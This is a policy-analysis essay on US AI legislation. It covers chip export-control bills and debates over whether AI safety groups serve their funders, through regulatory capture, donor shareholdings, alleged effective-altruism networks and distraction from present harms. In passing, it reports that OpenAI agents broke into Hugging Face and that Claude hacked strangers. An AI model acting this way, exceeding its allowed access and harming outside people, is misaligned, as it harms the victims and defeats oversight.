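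Suppose a company can make 10,000 chips, American customers have ordered 9,000 and a Chinese company wants 3,000. The Chinese company could get only 1,000. If American orders exceeded the supply, it would get none, so the rule would have worked as a ban during such a shortage.

Microsoft, a major chip buyer that would have gained priority for purchases, supported the bill along with ARI, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it. The administration wanted American chips sold widely around the world and thought the bill would conflict with its recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

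The Senate passed it anyway in October, in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments. The House version of the defence bill omitted it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Weeks later the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

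Banks has since accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat his bill. That figure is probably the company's total for federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025. The White House's support probably helped Nvidia more than its lobbyists did. Meta spent several times as much on lobbying as Nvidia and still lost the fight over state AI laws.

#### The second attempt

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the original version. Chipmakers would still apply to the Commerce Department for licences to sell to China, but the department would have to give congressional committees 30 days' notice before approving certain licences. Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution.

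This check is weaker than it sounds, because a president whose own officials had approved a sale would probably veto the resolution. The version now headed for the defence bill has a firmer rule, which would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in data centres abroad.

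The same committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating with allied countries and then by applying American controls to their companies.

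By July, senior senators had put all three chip measures into their package of amendments to the defence bill. The technology industry strongly opposed them and the administration had not given its view, according to a news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures. The House had passed a defence bill without any such provisions. The measures were therefore in much the same position as the GAIN AI Act a year before, and might have ended the same way.

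In October 2025 the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies get around US chip export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that its chips had been diverted.

Leaders of both parties now back new limits. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final defence package. Both chambers still have to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than 50 years.

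Equipment makers won one concession, which now lets them service restricted machines in China with American permission. Nvidia also changed its position on location tracking, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Nvidia software to track where its processors are. This supports the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's argument that tracking is feasible, although Nvidia's software may not work the way the institute proposed.

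The scandal does not refute Huang's main argument that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, its Chinese rival Huawei gets a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. How much this matters depends on how soon Huawei can make comparable chips in large numbers, which the MATCH Act is meant to delay. The Blackwell ban changes less than the fight over it suggests, because Trump already says he opposes selling those chips to China. According to a summary from Banks's office, his July version would let sales of weaker chips such as the H200 continue if the Commerce Department certified that they would not reduce American supply.

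### Why export controls found more allies

Both the safety bills and the chip bills had already been drafted when a shocking event occurred, but the chip bills were much further along. Two had passed a House committee with almost no dissent, all three were in the Senate's amendment package, and the defence act gave them a deadline. The safety bills had received no committee vote and had no must-pass bill to be attached to.

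Members can also support chip controls without believing that AI might escape human control. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank, endorsed the Chip Security Act, whose sponsors include Lieu, because it sees a "global AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party (FDD Action, 2026). Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the bill as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. By contrast, rivalry with China is an argument against imposing safety duties, as it was against state AI laws.

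The two kinds of bill also burden different companies. Export controls mainly hurt Nvidia, AMD and chip equipment makers, and may help American AI companies that compete with Chinese companies for chips or customers. Safety bills impose duties on the AI companies themselves.

Chip exports also raise no question about state law, since foreign trade is a federal matter. A frontier safety bill has to address the existing laws of New York and California, which brings governors, state legislators and trade associations into the debate. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that the large developers and the safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Disagreement over state powers may be holding up the FRONTIER Act more than opposition to its safety rules.

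Finally, the government already licenses chip exports, so Congress only has to tell an existing office to be stricter, whereas the FRONTIER Act would need a new under secretary of commerce and a new profession of licensed verifiers. Officials evidently found it easier to stretch the powers they had than to wait for new ones. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

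The safety bills will expire with this Congress on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu still wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and will join the House Democratic leadership in January. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to advise Congress whenever an AI system malfunctions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities will press for frontier safety rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

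## Whether the advocacy serves its funders

Opponents of the AI safety groups often argue that the groups serve their funders rather than the public. Some say the groups want rules that would favour Anthropic over its competitors, or that their donors make money from fear of AI. Others describe them as one network that hides its coordination, or complain that talk of catastrophe distracts Congress from the harms AI already causes. The questions about money apply equally to the light-regulation groups, whose main donors run or invest in technology companies.

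### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders "aren't faking it". Albergotti is probably right, but a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also hurts its competitors. The rules Anthropic asks for are therefore better evidence of whether its advocacy serves its own interests than its motives are.

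In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of capture, established companies ask for strict rules, such as licences, because they can afford to comply and new competitors cannot. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture more broadly, as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, lobbying for a good law isn't capture, even if the law helps the company's business, but using influence to keep rules too weak is.

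Capture can also happen when campaigners act in good faith. Economists call such campaigners "Baptists", after the churches that wanted alcohol banned for moral reasons while bootleggers profited from the bans. The R Street Institute argues that these groups teach lawmakers to focus mainly on a new technology's dangers, and that industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules to suit their own interests.

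In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations. Most of these experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none, but most did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts downplayed it. One reasoned that AI developers had not yet made their products a commercial success. That is no longer true, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The sample was small, and Wei was a fellow at RAND, which has received money from Coefficient Giving.

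#### What Anthropic has asked for

| Proposal | Anthropic's position | Who would bear the cost | Who would gain commercially |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Supported | AI companies with revenue above $500 million a year, including Anthropic | Smaller companies, which are exempt |
| The 2025 freeze on state AI laws | Opposed | People whom the state laws protect | AI developers, including Anthropic |
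| Limits on chip exports to China | Supports | Nvidia, AMD and Chinese developers | American developers, including Anthropic |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Wrote it | Frontier developers | Developers that now face state safety laws |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Proposed | Frontier developers | Depends on the wording |

SB 53 makes large AI companies publish their safety protocols, with a threshold reported in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The law fits Stigler's account poorly because it exempts the new competitors that an established company would want to block. The FRONTIER Act also exempts developers with little revenue from its yearly audits.

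The thresholds do not protect medium-sized companies, though. If complying cost every company $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of it and one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Anthropic had also published a safety policy since 2023. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law because doing so forces competitors to match them. SB 53 may well have had that effect, but this is regulatory capture only if the public is worse off when every large developer publishes its protocols.

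Anthropic's position on chips fits Sacks's charge better, because export limits hold back its Chinese competitors. Dario Amodei says the policy has caused problems with industry partners on whom Anthropic is "very dependent", and that the company has given up sales by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled firms. Weaker competition from China could still be worth much more to Anthropic than these losses. Many members of Congress support the limits for military reasons, so Anthropic's gain doesn't show that the limits harm the public.

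The most damaging evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that leaked in the autumn of 2026. It would override significant parts of state law on AI safety. Commerce Department officials could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but only with a supporting assessment from an independent evaluator. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act and thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

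Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and that the company would revise it to preserve more of the states' role. He also pointed out that some members of Congress will only support a law that limits the states. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this was far from the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always demanded in exchange for preemption.

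If the draft is an attempt at capture, it is the opposite of the kind Sacks described. Anthropic asked for looser constraints than many of its allies wanted, and it offered supporters of light regulation part of what they had sought since 2025.

The waiting period is harder to classify. If it applied only to a model that set a new record, a competitor some months behind could keep working while the leader waited. If it applied equally to every frontier developer, it would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and says it delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify either one. That is a good reason to want outside inspection, which a law could require. Vice President JD Vance said that companies "begging the government to regulate them"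 looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

#### OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz

In 2023 Stigler's account fitted OpenAI better than Anthropic. Sam Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed the idea. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) records that Altman also told senators a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers from innovating. A licence that exempted them would have kept out few newcomers. OpenAI has since stopped supporting chip export controls, according to Mowshowitz, and its president has helped fund Leading the Future.

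Andreessen Horowitz wants few rules, so only the broader definition of capture could apply to it. In 2023 the firm promised to fund "like-minded candidates", and one person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this to mean it opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also list the firm among companies that have themselves made seemingly self-serving accusations of capture.

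Arguments for weak rules are common. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories about European AI legislation and international AI summits. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, and the dominant narratives were about regulation stifling innovation and "red tape". The count measures how often such arguments appeared in the news, but not whether they were wrong or changed a law.

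Since Congress has passed no major AI law, the best candidates for successful capture are in the states. The maximum fines in New York's RAISE Act, for example, were cut by 90% before the governor signed it. The public lost out if a fine of $1 million is too small to make a company worth many billions obey. No one has shown that lobbying caused the cut.

Groups other than AI developers could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies would also try to influence an AI regulator to protect their incomes. That argument supports giving any new regulator narrow powers and an open process, but it doesn't show that the safety groups' proposals would benefit Anthropic.

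### The donors' Anthropic shares

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass published a long accusation on X that drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises it without vouching for it. Some steps in Bass's argument are much better supported than others.

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and it valued the stake at $500 million that November. Forbes later estimated that the stake was at most 0.8% of the company. The stake would therefore be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and up to $12 billion at its valuation of $1.5 trillion that November. For comparison, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away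 a little over $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures.

Outsiders can't confirm the size of the stake. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments into general categories and does not name Anthropic.

Good Ventures has no staff and relies heavily on Coefficient Giving's advice. Coefficient funds the Tarbell Center and many of the groups that want Congress to act on AI. Bass says Coefficient also supports METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has assessed Anthropic's. He concludes that Moskovitz's money pays for warnings about AI and favourable reviews of Anthropic, that these raise the value of the Anthropic shares, and that the shares then pay for more warnings and reviews.

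#### The replies

Moskovitz wrote, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." If so, he cannot spend the profits on himself, which answers the charge of greed. But his foundation will have much more to give away if Anthropic does well, and a donor may find it hard to want a policy that would leave him less to give.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient. That is a fair correction, but the foundation that holds them can still spend the proceeds on Coefficient's recommendation. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and that person's duties at Coefficient. This would cover an employee married to somebody at Anthropic, but not obviously a funder whose endowment depends on a company that Coefficient's grantees assess.

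METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from the developers, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. Its rules on gifts have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would take money from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funds. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts from frontier companies' employees. That rule excludes money from Anthropic's staff but not from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares.

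#### Would the advocacy raise the share price?

Bass's conclusion depends on safety advocacy making Anthropic more valuable. Some of it might, because a good review from a respected evaluator could help the company sell to cautious businesses, and warnings about how powerful AI is also advertise the technology.

Most of what the groups ask Congress for would probably lower the value of a stake in Anthropic. Before its listing, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Audits, delays and a government power to block models could do the same. If strict federal rules reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, a stake worth $12 billion would lose $600 million. A donor who cared only about the share price would have been better off funding campaigns for lighter rules.

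Bass's account mostly misses one conflict of interest. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, as The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports. Redwood therefore investigated OpenAI while relying on a funder whose main donors hold shares in OpenAI's biggest competitor. OpenAI chose Redwood and presumably knew who funded it, but members of Congress who read the findings may not know.

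#### Money from Anthropic's own staff

The problem is likely to grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees have also promised large gifts but cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the *Effective Altruism Forum*, asks what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it. This objection is stronger than Bass's because it doesn't require a plot. A group that expects its next large grant to come from Anthropic's employees has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic even if nobody asks it to.

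Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing, into a public benefit fund. The company says the fund will not pay for lobbying or political donations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). The fund could still make large gifts to nonprofits, including think tanks, whose research usually doesn't count as lobbying.

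More donors from outside the industry would make these groups less dependent on it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. But Berger expects much of the future growth in American philanthropy to come from AI fortunes, so having more donors may not reduce that dependence much.

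The funders of the light-regulation network have a simpler conflict of interest. Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz stand to gain money from lighter rules and have not said they will give all of it to charity. Their interest in the outcome is at least as strong as Moskovitz's and more personal.

### Claims of a hidden network

The administration and its allies have also attacked effective altruism (EA), a movement many of these donors and researchers have ties to. Sacks says that EA organisations are part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026).

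About a week later, a memo about the movement by an outside political adviser to President Trump circulated in the White House. The memo, which Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained and reported in *Scoop*, accuses EA of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. Its section "The Anthropic knot" covers his family's link to Open Philanthropy through his sister Daniela's marriage. The memo also discusses abortion, veganism and shrimp welfare at length but does not connect any of them directly to Amodei.

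These connections are real, and Anthropic has sometimes played them down. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". An *Effective Altruism Forum* post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, called it dishonest to suggest that the company lacked strong ties to the movement. Critics who allege concealment can fairly cite this example, though the information was already public.

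#### The evidence for coordination

Much of the online argument began after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* recounts how right-wing influencers suspected a campaign. Bass traced the money to groups such as METR, and others then traced it to effective altruism.

The Stanford Review makes the most detailed case. It lists people's old jobs, romantic partners, political donations and *Effective Altruism Forum* accounts, and shows that many of the groups share funders. It notes that Anthropic is the largest contributor to Jay Obernolte's campaign and the second largest to Ted Lieu's. It also reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his announcement from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Nathan Calvin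 of Encode was one of three people who reposted the announcement within 15 minutes.

The timing is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement and told a newspaper about it in advance. He may have told some allies too. Companies and politicians often make announcements this way. The timing does not show that a funder or Anthropic was directing him, and his post attacked Anthropic.

The rest of the evidence mostly shows that people in the field know each other. AI safety was a tiny field ten years ago, so its senior people were bound to have worked together, and some married each other. Shared funders can make groups more alike by choosing which ones survive. But the Stanford Review offers no evidence that funders direct the groups, such as an instruction to take a position or a grant that ended because a group refused. It also says that Anthropic is the main source of money for the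 super PAC Jobs and Democracy, although Anthropic barred its gifts from use in elections.

Safety groups coordinate some of their work openly. Encode and Guidelight openly supported the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and safety groups regularly join coalition letters. The attack on EA looks coordinated in much the same way, since a memo and several officials made similar points in the same month. The attack may not have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll from around that time in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown. But people had also just heard about Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in, which may have affected their views.

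#### Subpoenas and public quarrels

OpenAI had pursued a similar suspicion in court. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk in 2025, it subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including Encode and the Midas Project, about their funding and any connection with Musk. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting part of Musk's argument, and OpenAI said this raised fair questions about who was behind the group. Both groups denied that Musk had funded them.

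Subpoenas are a better way to find out whether funders direct the advocacy than studying personal ties, such as who once shared a house, because a court can force people to produce documents. But OpenAI's request to Encode also covered Encode's communications about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Responding to a large company's subpoena may be expensive enough to deter a small nonprofit from criticising the company again, even if the nonprofit has nothing to hide.

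The groups in the supposed network disagree publicly about important things. Calvin attacked Anthropic over its draft bill in the autumn of 2026, its huge computing deals and its decision to drop a commitment to slow down unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe. He also criticised a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers, and Anthropic later walked the letter back. In a long reply, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill and the letter better, but he defended the safety policy and said that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's complaints.

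There have been other disagreements. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the narrow focus on catastrophe that Anthropic prefers, and Transformer criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors. On the *Effective Altruism Forum*, *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a post that calls Anthropic's governance weak and accuses a co-founder of lying about severance agreements. Allies can disagree and still work together on other things, so this doesn't rule out coordination. But central control by Anthropic is unlikely, since Encode was fighting the company over the wording of a federal law that mattered to both.

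Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that his organisation supports the movement without directing it, and that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years. Sacks thinks the movement wants too much control over AI companies. Critics on the left are just as hostile to EA but think it serves a different purpose. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that its ideas help very rich people, including the owners of AI companies, to justify their wealth and power.

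### Distraction from present harms

Some researchers who want strong regulation say that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. A typical example is *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot*, from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The German group AlgorithmWatch takes a milder view in its *Position Paper*, accepting that long-term risks are serious but arguing that hypothetical systems get outsized attention while existing ones already need governing.

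*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects several versions of the argument that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. According to this argument, such talk makes a company's product sound powerful and its executives sound indispensable, and lets the company call for regulation of future machines while avoiding rules on copyright, surveillance or pay.

#### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people on how these narratives affect public opinion. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated various dangers.

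Reading about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which stayed higher than their concern about catastrophe. In one experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The next experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

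This is good evidence that one kind of worry does not simply replace the other in people's minds. But the participants were members of the public who had just read a few headlines, not committee chairs who can take up only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding or regulatory attention.

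Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. A safety group that wants public support therefore has reason to talk about these present harms rather than push them aside.

#### What Congress attends to

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention is not always zero-sum and California passed laws on deepfakes while the debate about extinction was growing. Groups worried about present harms also clearly have access to Congress, though members may not act on what they hear. AI Now's co-director Amba Kak testified against the ten-year freeze on state AI laws in May 2025, and the group's staff testified to a House subcommittee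 on workers and to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Leach studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that the hope of large benefits pushed present harms aside by making them seem worth accepting. Ten of the 16 participants she counts came from the technology industry, and they spoke constantly about AI's benefits, its inevitability and competition with China. Senators repeated these ideas, often without the original caveats. For example, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not yet do so, and Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

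The fight over state laws is the best test of whether safety groups hurt efforts to address AI's present harms. Safety groups and AI Now both opposed the 2025 proposal to freeze state AI laws, including those on deepfakes and discrimination. If the safety groups had cared only about extinction, they might have accepted a deal that protected rules on frontier models and gave up the rest.

The next federal bill could still cause a conflict. If Congress passes a law on catastrophic risks, such as the FRONTIER Act, members may feel they have dealt with AI. Groups that care about present harms would then have to get rules from the states or persuade Congress to take up AI again, and Congress has taken years over its first AI law.
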